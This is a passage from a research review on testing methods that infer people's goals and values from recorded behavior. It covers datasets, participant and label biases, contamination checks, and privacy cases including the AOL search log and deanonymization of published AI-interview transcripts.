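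Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the system in *Behavior Latticing* to infer why people do things. It records the user's screen for at least four days and lists what the user did. It then looks for observations that conflict or form a pattern, first within each day and then across days. The same observation can support several conclusions. For example, someone who juggles administrative tasks may be taking on too much if she has also volunteered for extra duties, or she may be putting off harder work if her important tasks remain unfinished.

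Nine people rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to +3. Half of the 174 ratings were for the new system's statements and half were for statements from General User Models. Participants found the new statements much more revealing of who they were (an average of 1.17 against −0.37) but somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72). Zhao and colleagues conclude that the extra depth did not reduce accuracy, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). With nine raters, however, the test could easily have missed a real drop in accuracy.

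Some errors came from reading too much into behavior. In a second study with 12 other people, the system inferred that the time one man spent cooking with friends was harming his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but did not see this as a problem. Another participant's recordings covered only her spring break, and she said the statements described who she was at that moment.

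Sapkota and colleagues built Tempo to identify "personal strivings", the psychologist Robert Emmons's term for pursuits that people keep returning to. Participants first answered 12 questions about their roles, routines, worries and priorities. The software then took screenshots on their laptops for seven days, with filters to remove private material. A language model grouped what was on the screen into single operations, then actions with an immediate purpose, then recurring activities and finally strivings. One participant's striving was to find a sense of purpose by mentoring others and following the development of their home country.

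Of the 19 people who signed up, 14 finished the week with enough data. In the laboratory, they each rated about five striving statements on a scale from −3 to +3. Ratings of whether a statement "accurately describes something I actually do or try to do" averaged 1.25, and 80% of the statements scored 1 or higher. A statement could fit this wording even if it described a habit and not a goal, so participants also rated whether each one captured something that mattered to them (1.46 on average) and whether it described an ongoing pattern (1.35).

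The code for all three systems is public, so other researchers can repeat the procedures with new volunteers, but the recordings are not public. Sapkota and colleagues deleted all data from participants' devices after the study, and the other two teams released their software without their participants' emails or screens. A new method therefore can't be tested on the same participants, and researchers who want to compare two methods have to run both on new recordings, as Zhao and colleagues did.

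### What a participant's agreement shows

Participants know things about themselves that no screenshot contains, so their verdicts are more informative than an onlooker's. But they gave those verdicts after reading the system's answer, and a plausible answer is easy to accept. People often take vague descriptions of personality to be uniquely true of themselves, a tendency known as the Barnum effect. Sapkota and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that several participants accepted statements without checking the evidence because the statements felt validating.

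How much this matters depends on how readily people accept wrong statements. Suppose that participants accept 95% of the correct statements and 20% of the wrong ones. If they accept 80% overall, the share of correct statements, x, satisfies

0.95x + 0.20(1 − x) = 0.80,

so x is 80%. If they accept 60% of the wrong statements, the same calculation gives 57%. Researchers could estimate the acceptance rate for wrong statements by mixing in some that the system wrote about other participants. None of the three studies reports such a check. It would be especially useful here because the participants had a lot in common. Shaikh and colleagues recruited mostly at an academic institution, and Sapkota and colleagues through word of mouth and internal channels at theirs. A statement about protecting research time from other commitments would suit many of these people.

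Tempo has a further problem, because participants had already told it what mattered to them. Six of the 12 opening questions asked what "matters most to you or concerns you most" in an area of life, such as work or health. After the week, participants rated whether each of Tempo's statements captured something that mattered to them. If someone writes that family matters most and Tempo returns a statement about family, their agreement shows only that Tempo used their answer.

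Sapkota and colleagues also ran the system on the same recordings without the self-description. The share of statements rated accurate barely changed, from 80% to 79%, so the self-description can't explain the system's accuracy. But the share rated as capturing something that mattered fell from 87% to 73%. The self-description may have helped the system interpret the behavior, or the system may have repeated what participants had told it. One participant complained that Tempo relied too heavily on the self-description when interpreting mundane actions. A test of value inference should use the version without the self-description.

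A third version, which also inferred strivings directly from screenshots without the intermediate levels, scored 79% for accuracy too. One participant said that many of its statements described things they merely did, such as using a terminal or watching YouTube. In this study and in Shaikh and colleagues' email test, accuracy ratings barely differed between methods that produced noticeably different statements, so they are a poor basis for choosing a method.

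Asking people to rate what a system does with its inferences avoids some of these problems. In their second study, Zhao and colleagues had an AI agent propose ways to help with participants' current tasks. Participants rated how well each proposal addressed their underlying needs on a scale from 1 to 7. Proposals based on inferred motives averaged 4.60, compared with 3.84 for proposals based only on the task. Flattery was less of a risk because participants were judging an offer of help. But some of the offers, such as splitting a report into small steps with breaks, would help almost anyone, whatever their motives.

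Collecting the participant's own answer before the system gives its answer is better still. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a chatbot over about a month and fill in a questionnaire about their values. A language model then answered the same questionnaire for each person, using only the chats. Its answers agreed moderately with the participants' own, but it overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. When participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers. Even so, 13 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues would have missed the model's errors if they had asked only for that general verdict.

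### Goals that the person helps to write

Sapkota and colleagues regard strivings as "interpretive artifacts" that the person and the system work out together, and do not claim that Tempo discovers a person's goals. Participants could reword, merge or delete strivings and move activities between them, and Tempo must preserve these edits in later rounds. One participant wanted the system to suggest alternatives when a striving was wrong, because "I don't really know what the goal is myself".

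If that participant is typical, people often have no finished answer for the system to find, so a score for how close it came would be meaningless. Having people edit what the system proposes is a reasonable way to design an assistant, which can be useful without being right about the person from the start. But a striving the participant has edited and approved can't serve as ground truth for testing the system that proposed it.

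But some of the corrections concern facts about what the person was doing. Tempo grouped messages about paperwork and coordinating a paper under the first author's supposed wish to be visible in the research community. The author had only been doing administrative work, and removed the activity. People can make such corrections from memory even if they can't say what their life's purpose is. If researchers saved these corrections and hid them from the method under test, they would have labels for the step from actions to activities, though the step from activities to strivings would still depend on interpretation.

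### Choices with written reasons

Public consultations are another source of evidence, because participants make a choice about a real issue and explain it. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, used a 2020 survey on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Its 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies, such as letting the market decide or leaving energy to the residents. They could then write a reason for each policy they had given points to, and 876 of them wrote 3,229 reasons in total. Four annotators had labeled the values in these reasons, and Liscio and colleagues kept the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

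The choice-only method for ranking a person's values links each policy to every value mentioned in at least 20 of the reasons given for it. A value's score is the number of points the person gave to the policies linked to it. The reason-only method ranks values by how often the person mentioned them.

For example, a hypothetical participant gives 60 points to "residents do it themselves" and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places. All five values are linked to the residents' policy, but only cost-effectiveness and nature are linked to large-scale generation. She writes one reason, for the residents' policy, and it mentions only self-determination.

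| Value | Score from choices | Score after using her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 60 + 40 = 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 60 + 40 = 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |

Her choices rank cost-effectiveness and nature highest, but the reason she gives mentions neither. When choices and reasons conflict, Liscio and colleagues go by the reason. They assume that the values ranked above self-determination played no part in her support for the residents' policy, and remove the links between those values and that policy for her, so both values lose 60 points. A further rule breaks ties in favor of values the person mentioned, which moves self-determination ahead of leadership and cooperation into first place. If a person's reasons conflict with each other, such as when they defend one policy with leadership and another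 with self-determination, each value counts only toward the policy it was used to defend.

These rules rest on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate, so the values that guided a choice should appear in the explanation. But people leave out what they take for granted. The participant may not have mentioned cost because she assumed that any sensible plan would be affordable, and the method would then wrongly move cost down her ranking.

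Choices alone are even less reliable in this survey. Cost-effectiveness is linked to all six policies, so it gets the full 100 points and ranks first, alone or tied, for everyone.

To compare the methods, two evaluators read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They agreed in only 122 of the 269 comparisons (45%) where both gave an answer. On those 122, the method that combined choices and reasons matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as the one based on choices alone, and reasons alone did nearly as well. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the evaluators had read the reasons and so were likely to agree with a method that gives priority to them. The evaluators also inferred the participants' values from the same material as the methods, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

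Asking participants about the conflicts would help to explain them. The software may have misread the text, and the participant could correct it. Or the conflict may be real, since people do not always act on the values they profess, and the participant could add a reason or reconsider the choice. Liscio and colleagues propose starting with the people whose choices and reasons lead to the most different rankings. They could only simulate this, because the survey was over. Each time the procedure selected a participant, they revealed the annotators' existing labels and used them to train the software that detects values in text.

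The procedure did no better than choosing participants at random. It tended to select people who had written few reasons, because a ranking based on one or two mentions consists mostly of ties and so differs a lot from the ranking based on choices. The simulation tested whom to ask and did not measure how much participants' answers would improve the rankings.

The survey can still support a modest test of value inference. A tester can give a method only the points and check whether it predicts which values the participant mentioned. The labels are annotators' interpretations of the participant's own words, and they are independent of the behavior given to the method.

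### Value questionnaires

Questionnaires measure lasting values more directly. The most widely used are based on Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle so that neighboring values have compatible motives and opposite values are in tension. According to *Whose Values?* (2025), the original 10 values came from a 56-item survey of 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries, and the refined set of 19 came from a 57-item survey of 6,059 people in 10 countries. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how much each person resembles them. The ratings produce a single ranking of the respondent's priorities, according to *Value Faces* (2026).

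The questionnaire answers are useful for testing because they exist before any inference and have the same format for everyone. A researcher can compare them across people, repeat the questionnaire a year later, and score an inference method on each value separately. However, the ranking is a self-report and doesn't record what the person did.

Some instruments add questions about behavior. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) describes the Everyday Behavior Questionnaire, in which people rate how often they did each of 85 behaviors in the past year, relative to how often they had the opportunity. The items are grouped by the value they are supposed to express. But these reports come from the same person as the value ratings, so someone who likes to think of herself as generous may overstate both her generosity and her donations. Frequency ratings also leave out the specific situations and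 the actions people took in them, which a method that works from behavior needs.

Yao and colleagues collected both general values and judgments about concrete situations from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. They then chose realistic questions about matters such as family duties, ranked the values relevant to each one, and wrote an answer. The dataset, Re3Culture, contains answers to more than 6,000 such questions.

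The questionnaire predicted the rankings poorly. When two values differed in importance in a concrete situation, a participant's questionnaire answers predicted their order correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Priorities also changed with the topic. On average, conformity ranked above self-direction in questions about law and rights, but self-direction ranked far above conformity in questions about personal life choices.

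Part of the mismatch may be measurement error, because a language model translated the values that participants named into Schwartz's categories. Even so, the result suggests that a questionnaire is a poor label for a single episode. A method that perfectly recovered everyone's priorities in these situations would agree with their questionnaires on only about 53% of the pairs, and would look useless. The questionnaire is a fairer reference for inferences that draw on many situations. Re3Culture's own rankings suit single situations better, though its participants wrote about what is appropriate and nobody observed what they did.

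A more complete dataset would combine these methods. Participants would fill in a value questionnaire, record their behavior for several separate weeks, and explain a random sample of their choices before seeing any inferences about their values, then answer the questionnaire again months later. None of the studies described here did all of this.

| Dataset or system | Size | Participants | Source of the label | Publication and access |
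|---|---|---|---|---|
| General User Models | 200 emails per person; five days of screens | 18 people; 5 people | Participants' verdicts on the system's statements | 2025; code public, recordings not released |
| Behavior latticing | 174 ratings | 9 people | Participants' ratings of the system's statements | 2026; code public, recordings not released |
| Tempo | One week of screens | 14 people | Participants' ratings and edits; a self-description given beforehand | 2026; code public, data deleted from devices |
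| Chats collected by Yun and colleagues | About a month; 159 messages per person on average | 20 people | Participants' own value questionnaire | 2026; code public, chat logs deleted |
| Súdwest-Fryslân energy survey | 3,229 written reasons | 1,376 people, 876 of whom gave reasons | Participants' reasons, with values labeled by annotators | Survey from 2020; ask the makers |
| Re3Culture | More than 6,000 answered questions | More than 700 people in four countries | Participants' questionnaires and their ranking of values in each situation | 2026; ask the makers |

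## How collection methods bias the test

A method's score can be misleading even when the dataset's goal labels are accurate. The participants may differ from the people the method is meant for, the researchers may have discarded the hardest sessions, and the study may have changed what people did.

### Who takes part

Many participants in goal-labeled datasets are students or crowd workers. In *Testing the Waters*, Snowberg and Yariv (2021) gave a paid survey of behavior to a representative sample of Americans, workers on Mechanical Turk, and nearly all the undergraduates at one university. Only 1% of the workers were 65 or older, compared with 13% of the representative sample, and 32% had incomes below $20,000, compared with 17%. Correlations between behaviors were similar in all three groups, but the students' answers were the least noisy.

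If that difference also holds in goal-directed tasks, it affects any method that uses the noisy-choice model. Suppose two goals favor opposite options by 1 point each. One choice then shifts the odds between the goals by a factor of exp(β), which is 7.4 when β = 2 and 2.7 when β = 1. A method tuned on careful students would therefore be overconfident about other people's goals.

Recruitment can also change how common each goal is. OPeRA recruited shoppers through personal contacts (snowball sampling) and required all of them to be planning an Amazon purchase in the next several weeks. If a method learns from these shoppers how often visitors intend to buy, its prior probability of buying intent will be too high for other visitors.

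A tester can't make two chat collections interchangeable by balancing their topics, because users' messages can also differ with the source of the sample. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to tell from users' messages alone which of seven datasets a conversation came from. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for chance, and it recognized 86% of the conversations with paid crowd workers. When they matched three pairs of datasets by topic, type of request and conversation length, accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

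People also write differently to machines. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) found that customers' messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar than messages to chatbots, but were no more informative. MultiWOZ and ESConv contain conversations between people, so a method that relies on their phrasing may do worse with chatbot users. The effect is probably modest, because adding rewritten messages in other styles to the training data in the same study raised accuracy at identifying chatbot users' intents by only 2.9%.

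Some crowd workers now let a language model do the task for them. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes software that logs pasting, typing and mouse movement to help detect this, but warns against automatically excluding people who use assistive technology. The blind participants in the A11y-CUA recordings used only the keyboard, so a check that requires mouse movement could exclude the people who make that dataset valuable.

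### Which sessions remain

A corpus that keeps only successful sessions leaves out the goals that people abandoned. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) describes 31,865 Amazon sessions, of which 4,432 (14%) ended in a purchase and the rest ended with the shopper leaving. If the researchers had kept only the purchases, a method that always answered "to buy something" would have looked almost perfect. But if, for example, every buyer and 30% of those who left had come to buy, that answer would be right in only about 40% of all sessions.

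Changed goals are also hard to detect in a corpus that includes only sessions ending in a purchase and treats the item bought as the goal. Such a corpus omits a shopper who gives up on a tent because of the price, and it records one who came for a tent but bought a lamp as a lamp buyer. The main test on the Linux Plan Corpus likewise used only successful sessions.

Length filters remove a different group. Wang, Lu and colleagues discarded OPeRA sessions with fewer than five actions, citing earlier work in which meaningful sessions had at least six or seven. This removes accidental visits, but also quick purchases by shoppers who already know what they want, such as someone who buys her usual batteries in three clicks.

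Participants and recording software also leave material out. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, people could pause the screen recording and delete private screenshots before the system processed them, so private goals, such as finding a divorce lawyer, are probably underrepresented. In *Beyond Screen Time*, a 2026 study of app use, the Danish participants' logs cover ten social media apps on each person's main phone. If someone finds a recipe in one of these apps and orders the ingredients on a laptop, the log omits the order.

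### Choosing a goal from a list

Picking from the Linux corpus's 19 goal types is easier than naming the goal unaided. Suppose a recognizer can identify the goal from the commands in 40% of sessions, and can only narrow the list to three in the rest. Guessing among those three adds 0.6 × 1/3, or 20 percentage points, so it scores 60%.

Results on WAGIBench, the benchmark for smart glasses, support the same conclusion. The best models did much better when they chose from four options than when they wrote the goal themselves, but the two versions use different scales, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the options helped.

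A list also guarantees that the right answer is among the options. If 15% of a service's users have goals that aren't on the list, the method can't be more than 85% accurate for those users as a whole, however well it did in the test. A tester can estimate how well a method handles missing goals by adding "none of these" to the list and removing the correct goal from the options for some test items.

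### Being watched and asked for reasons

*Reactivity* is a change in behavior caused by measuring it. Some evidence suggests that recording alone causes little reactivity. *How we browse* (2021) tracked 31 people's web browsing over 14 days and found no significant change in their level of activity. Only two of them said they had altered their behavior. However, the study compared the first week with the second and had no unobserved group, so it could not detect a change that lasted the full 14 days.

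*An examination of the effects of eye-tracking on behavior in psychology experiments* (Worthy, Lahey and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without an eye tracker across six questionnaires and five tasks, and found a difference only in a gambling task. Participants with the tracker accepted fewer gambles of low expected value and took longer to decide on them. A method that inferred attitudes to risk from these choices would wrongly count an effect of the equipment as a preference.

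Asking people to talk while they act can have a larger effect, depending on what they are asked to report. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, explain the standard distinction. In classic thinking aloud, people voice whatever is already on their minds, such as the intermediate results of a sum, or put an image into words. But to give reasons, people must retrieve them from memory or make them up on the spot.

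The main evidence on thinking aloud is a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reports that voicing thoughts did not affect performance on average, but explaining them improved it. Hertzum and Holmegaard add that voicing thoughts made tasks take longer. One exception to the average effect on performance is a study cited by Double and Birney, in which older adults who thought aloud gained about 11 IQ points on a reasoning test, while younger adults showed no such effect.

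Performance is a narrow measure for value inference because two people can reach the same result in different ways. *Scrutinising usability evaluation* (Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen, 2009) compared people who used websites in silence with people who thought aloud, either in the classic way or in the looser way common in usability tests, where evaluators also ask for reasons and opinions. Classic thinking aloud did little except prolong the tasks. People who thought aloud in the looser way also issued more commands to move within and between pages, which could lead a method to infer wrongly that they were unsure what they wanted.

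The ARC-AGI-3 recordings are close to the classic form of thinking aloud, since players said whatever they were thinking. OPeRA used pop-ups to ask shoppers for the reasons behind their actions. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite research in which giving reasons led people to look for the option they could best justify instead of the best one. A shopper who has just explained a click may therefore choose products that are easier to justify. Because the pop-ups appeared at random, a tester could measure this effect by comparing what shoppers did after a pop-up with what they did after similar actions without one. The comparison would need a record of every pop-up, including those that shoppers closed.

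### Doing what the study seems to want

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly, which economists call an *experimenter demand effect*. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, estimated its size by deliberately creating it. In one money-sharing game, the researchers told some participants that they expected them to give more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. If the hints in an ordinary study are weaker than these messages, the average amount people would give without any hints lies between the two groups' averages.

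Across 11 tasks and about 19,000 participants, the gap between the groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations with the weaker message. If behavior follows a bell curve, the average member of the higher group would exceed about 55% of the lower group. When participants were told they would do the researchers "a favor" by giving or working more (or less), the average gap was 0.6 standard deviations, which raises that share to about 73%. With the weaker message, de Quidt and colleagues found the largest gaps in games where one player decides how to treat another. Demand effects are therefore a particular concern in data used to infer how much people care about others.

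Results from other studies vary more. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results and found an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations toward the hypothesis, but the predicted range for a new study is −0.46 to 0.89, so some participants may do the opposite of what researchers seem to want. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), telling participants the hypothesis changed their beliefs about the study but not their behavior. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the impact is probably limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

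When a study assigns a goal or sets it through payoffs, participants' wish to please the researcher can help, because the researcher wants them to pursue that goal. Deal or No Deal uses this wish by instructing participants to try hard for points. In recordings of everyday life, the same wish produces misleading evidence of a person's values, as when someone has a more productive week than usual because researchers will see her screen. Experiments on sharing money can't show how large that effect is.

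### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a test has K possible goals and a share e of the labels is wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the wrong goals. A method identifies the person's real goal with probability a, and its mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels. It can get credit in two ways:

- The method and the label are both right, with probability a(1 − e).
- The method is wrong and the label contains the same wrong goal, with probability (1 − a) × e ÷ (K − 1).

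The measured accuracy is therefore

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e ÷ (K − 1).

With five goals, 20% wrong labels and a true accuracy of 90%, this gives

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 ÷ 4 = 0.725.

A method that is right nine times in ten appears to be right less than three times in four, and a perfect method would score 80%. A tester who has a good estimate of e can reverse the calculation:

a = (m − e ÷ (K − 1)) ÷ (1 − e − e ÷ (K − 1)).

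For the example, that is (0.725 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, which returns 90%.

Differences between methods also shrink, in this case to three-quarters of their real size. If one method is right 94% of the time and another 90%, they will score 75.5% and 72.5%. If each method is tested on a separate sample, detecting the difference would take more than four times as many recordings as it would with perfect labels.

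### When the labeler and the model make the same mistakes

Label errors can also raise a score. If 20% of the labels are wrong, as before, a second method that has learned the labeler's habits might repeat all of the labeler's mistakes and make its own on another 10% of the recordings. Its true accuracy would be 70%, but it would agree with the labels 90% of the time. The test would rank it far above the first method, which is right about 90% of people but scores 72.5%.

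This can happen whenever the labeler and the method rely on the same assumptions. The two observers of the truck booking made the same wrong guess, and a model could easily make it too. The risk is greatest when one model does both jobs, as GPT-4-Turbo did in EgoToM. In the collection of Amazon sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a reason for each of 230,965 actions, so a test that used those reasons as labels would favor models that explain shopping as Claude does. Having the same model check its own work doesn't help. Zhang and Yu had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite messages to be more or less polite and then score the results. If Claude misunderstood politeness, its scores would not reveal the mistake.

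To check whether a method makes the same errors as the dataset's labels, a tester needs a sample of recordings with independent evidence of the goal, such as the original instruction. The tester then looks at the recordings whose labels are wrong. If the errors are unrelated, a method that chooses among five goals with 90% accuracy should repeat the wrong label in only 0.1 ÷ 4, or 2.5%, of these cases. If it repeats the wrong label in half of them, its score on the full dataset is too high.

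### When the model has already read the answers

A language model's training data may include a public dataset and its labels. The model can then reproduce a memorized goal instead of inferring it, a problem known as *contamination*. Suppose a model can infer 60% of the goals but has memorized the labels for a quarter of the recordings. It will score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 70%.

To check whether a model was trained on a dataset, a tester can first compare dates. A dataset published after the model's training data ends is safe unless its recordings or labels were online earlier. For older datasets, a tester can give the model only the name of the website and the first action, then look for details it could not have inferred. If it writes "12-inch wheels" before the customer has opened a page about trucks, it was probably trained on the label. A tester can also change a detail throughout a recording,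 such as the destination of a flight. A model that still names the original city is relying on memory. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the model wasn't trained on the dataset, because memorized data can influence an answer without appearing in it word for word.

New recordings are the most reliable remedy, and for short tasks the payments are affordable. At CaSiNo's rates, paying two players who score 20 points each costs $7.33 per negotiation, so 300 new negotiations would cost about $2,200 before platform fees and staff time. A score of 70% on 300 independent cases would be accurate to within about five percentage points. Everyday behavior takes longer to collect. OPeRA's weekly payments came to at most about $1,000 for the shoppers who contributed, but the researchers also had to build a plugin, wait four weeks and remove personal details.

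Keeping the labels private makes a dataset useful for longer, but outsiders can't check the labels for errors. The owners have to do that themselves and also score every method. If the model runs on a company's servers, each test sends the recordings there. Developers who submit many versions can also gradually fit their method to the hidden labels by keeping the changes that raise the score.

### Control tests

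Testers can detect several of these problems without collecting new data. For a method that learns from examples, one test is to randomly shuffle the training labels among the recordings, retrain the method and score it against the correct test labels. The retrained method should do no better than a program that always predicts the most common goal. If it does, the test labels have probably leaked into the training or tuning, or the model had learned them in earlier training.

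For a language model that writes goals without further training, the tester can shuffle the test labels instead, so the judge compares each answer with the goal from a different recording. If the judge still accepts 20% of these pairs, either it is too lenient or the answers are so vague that they fit almost anyone.

Another control is a baseline that receives the situation but not the actions. For a web task, the situation includes the name of the site, the starting page and whatever the dataset contains about the person. If the baseline scores 45% and the full method scores 65%, only the 20-point difference is evidence that the method learns from people's actions.

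Suh and Chang used a similar procedure to find which parts of a conversation reveal its source. The classifier chose among three datasets and was right 72.5% of the time when it had all the user's messages, 68.8% with only the first message, and 36.4% with only the number of turns, which is close to the 33.3% expected by chance. When they left in the placeholders that some datasets use for names and other private details, accuracy rose to 78.7%. Removing parts of a recording in the same way can show whether a goal-inference method depends on clues to the recording's source.

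The last control is how the tester divides the data. OPeRA has about 14 sessions per shopper, so a random split puts sessions from nearly every shopper in both the training and the test data. If a shopper buys cat food every week, a method can then name her goal from her habits without interpreting the session. Putting all of a person's sessions in either the training or the test data, as with the CaSiNo negotiations, prevents this, but a test set with a fifth of the shoppers then has only about ten people. With so few people, it is better to hold out each person in turn, so that everyone is tested once. An assistant that will serve the same people for months may legitimately learn their habits, and in that case the better split is to train on each person's earlier sessions and test on the later ones.

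## Consent and privacy when intentions are recorded

In the invented OPeRA record, a woman clicks on a $34 kettle and explains that the handle looked easy for her mother to hold. A plain shopping log might show only the click, which reveals almost nothing private. Her rationale suggests that her mother has trouble with her hands, so the record now includes information about the health of someone who never took part in the study.

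Goal labels often reveal private facts that the recorded behavior doesn't. Someone who looks up the rent of a one-bedroom apartment may be curious, planning a divorce or helping a son move out, and an onlooker can't tell which. This ambiguity hinders researchers but protects the person, and researchers add goal labels to remove it. If the label is "find somewhere to live before I tell my husband", anyone who obtains the record learns of a plan she has kept from her husband. Other labels reveal debts, religious beliefs or an illness.

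Inferred goals can be as revealing as recorded ones. Sapkota and colleagues warn that the account of a person's goals that Tempo builds from weeks of screenshots may be more sensitive than any single screenshot, and they recommend protecting it like a login credential. An inferred goal may also be wrong, and others may then hold the person responsible for a goal she never had.

### The AOL search log

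At the end of July 2006, the internet company AOL posted a search log on its research website for anyone to download. According to *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006), which the advocacy group World Privacy Forum sent to the US Federal Trade Commission, the log contained 21,011,340 queries made from 657,426 accounts between March and May of that year. AOL had replaced user names with numbers, but each account kept the same number throughout, so a reader could follow one account's searches and see the time of each query and the site the user clicked on.

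AOL user 4417749 searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular subdivision, and several people with the last name Arnold. Schneier (2006), in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, quotes the New York Times report that traced these searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow there, who confirmed that they were hers. She often looked up her friends' medical problems, so a reader who assumed that she was searching for her own symptoms would have been wrong about her health as well as invading her privacy.

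The World Privacy Forum identified a probable minor from the log. It also found an account whose user had pasted part of a password reminder, including a name, into the search box. The account's other searches linked that name to a home address, a medical condition and a doctor. According to the complaint, the log could also expose people who had never used AOL, such as a client whose name a social worker had looked up.

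AOL removed the files about a week after posting them, but people had already copied them. By August 9, websites let anyone search the log by keyword or user number. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that AOL's chief technology officer left and the company fired two other employees. AOL settled a class action over the release in 2013.

AOL's privacy policy listed research among the uses of customers' information. The World Privacy Forum argued that customers would have taken this to mean research inside the company, and that AOL should have disclosed any plan to publish their searches. This reading is reasonable, since someone may be willing to let a company study her searches but not to let it publish them.

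Researchers still use the AOL query log. MacAvaney, Macdonald and Ounis (2022), in *Reproducing Personalised Session Search over the AOL Query Log*, explain that it is often the only dataset used to test search systems that take a user's earlier queries into account. They found archived copies of 93% of the pages users clicked, mostly from around the time of the searches, and released software that downloads the log and helps others rebuild the collection of pages. These copies make experiments more realistic. They also let a reader see roughly what each user saw, although nearly all the pages are home pages. Newer collections can't always replace the log. *The Archive Query Log* (2023), for example, presents a huge set of queries and results pages from web archives, but no information about users or sessions.

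In *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026), Choi, Jeong and colleagues used the searches of 1,000 AOL users to train and test language models that describe people's lasting interests and habits. In the test group, their main model condensed about 115 actions per person into about five of these descriptions, called "personas". The paper's paragraph on potential risks mentions profiling in general but not how the AOL data became public. People who used AOL in 2006 could hardly have agreed to this kind of analysis, because no such models existed then.

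The log is of little use for testing value inference in any case, because it contains no goal labels. TianGong-Qref is a better choice for studying when a searcher's goal changes, and its participants reviewed their queries before sharing them.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

On December 4, 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked people how they use AI at work. The participants were 125 scientists, 125 people in creative professions and 1,000 people from the general workforce. They described in their own words what they were trying to do and why, so the interviews could supply stated goals for a test. Anthropic removed some identifying details before publication.

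In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 of the scientists' interviews that mentioned a publication and linked six of them to specific published works, for less than 50 cents per attempt. A match with a paper narrows the speaker down to its authors, and some of the matches were theses, which have only one author.

The interviews contain remarks that could harm a scientist who was identified. Some participants doubted their own technical skills or criticized colleagues, and some described uses of AI that might break an employer's or journal's rules. Li expects the risk to grow as more of the projects discussed in the interviews are published.

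Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and to ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the dataset's description, but had taken no further action by January 8, 2026.

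Li objects that Anthropic has not disclosed the full consent process. The interviewer also assured people in the general workforce interviews that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. A participant could therefore have agreed to publication while believing that nobody would connect her with the transcript.

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, October 2026) covers all 1,250 interviews. For 43 of them (3.4%), repeated checks pointed to the same person each time. Li's six matches are 4.8% of all 125 scientists, which is not a much higher rate. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the 43 matches, because the participants' identities aren't public. Wrong matches also do harm, since they attribute a stranger's admissions to someone who may never have given an interview. Wen and Li informed Anthropic of their results and did not publish any names.

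### What participants need to agree to

People who install recording software agree to be recorded, but researchers studying their goals usually also need their consent to questions about their reasons, inferences about things they didn't say, publication, and reuse of their data to train or test models.

To consent to being recorded, participants need to know what the software captures and when. They can still forget about the recording after they agree to it. One of Tempo's participants forgot that the software was running and asked about its privacy protections only afterwards. In a long study, a visible sign that recording is on and an occasional reminder would help, although both may make people behave less naturally.

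Asking people for their reasons can lead them to disclose things they had not planned to share. Participants should therefore be able to skip such questions without losing money, unlike OPeRA's shoppers, whose weekly payment depended partly on giving rationales.

Consent to inference is the hardest kind to obtain, because people don't know what a program can work out about them. A shopper who is happy to share her grocery orders may not want a researcher to learn from them that she is drinking more than she used to. A consent form can't list every possible inference, but it can give realistic examples and rule out some subjects, such as health.

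Participants need to know who will be able to read the published data, that nobody can recall copies of it, and whether companies may train models on it. A trained model may memorize personal details, and removing one person's data from it is difficult. Sapkota and colleagues told participants that Google's Gemini model would process their screenshots, and the university's contract with Google prohibited training on the data.

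Crowd workers usually agree to one short task, but researchers may use their data for other purposes for years. Mind2Web collected recordings to train web agents, and other researchers later used them to test goal inference. This did little harm, because the workers had made up the tasks. CaSiNo carries more risk, because a method could use what players wrote about their own camping trips to guess at their health or family life. A worker who earns a couple of dollars for a short task is unlikely to study a long consent form, so the first screen should mention publication and reuse.

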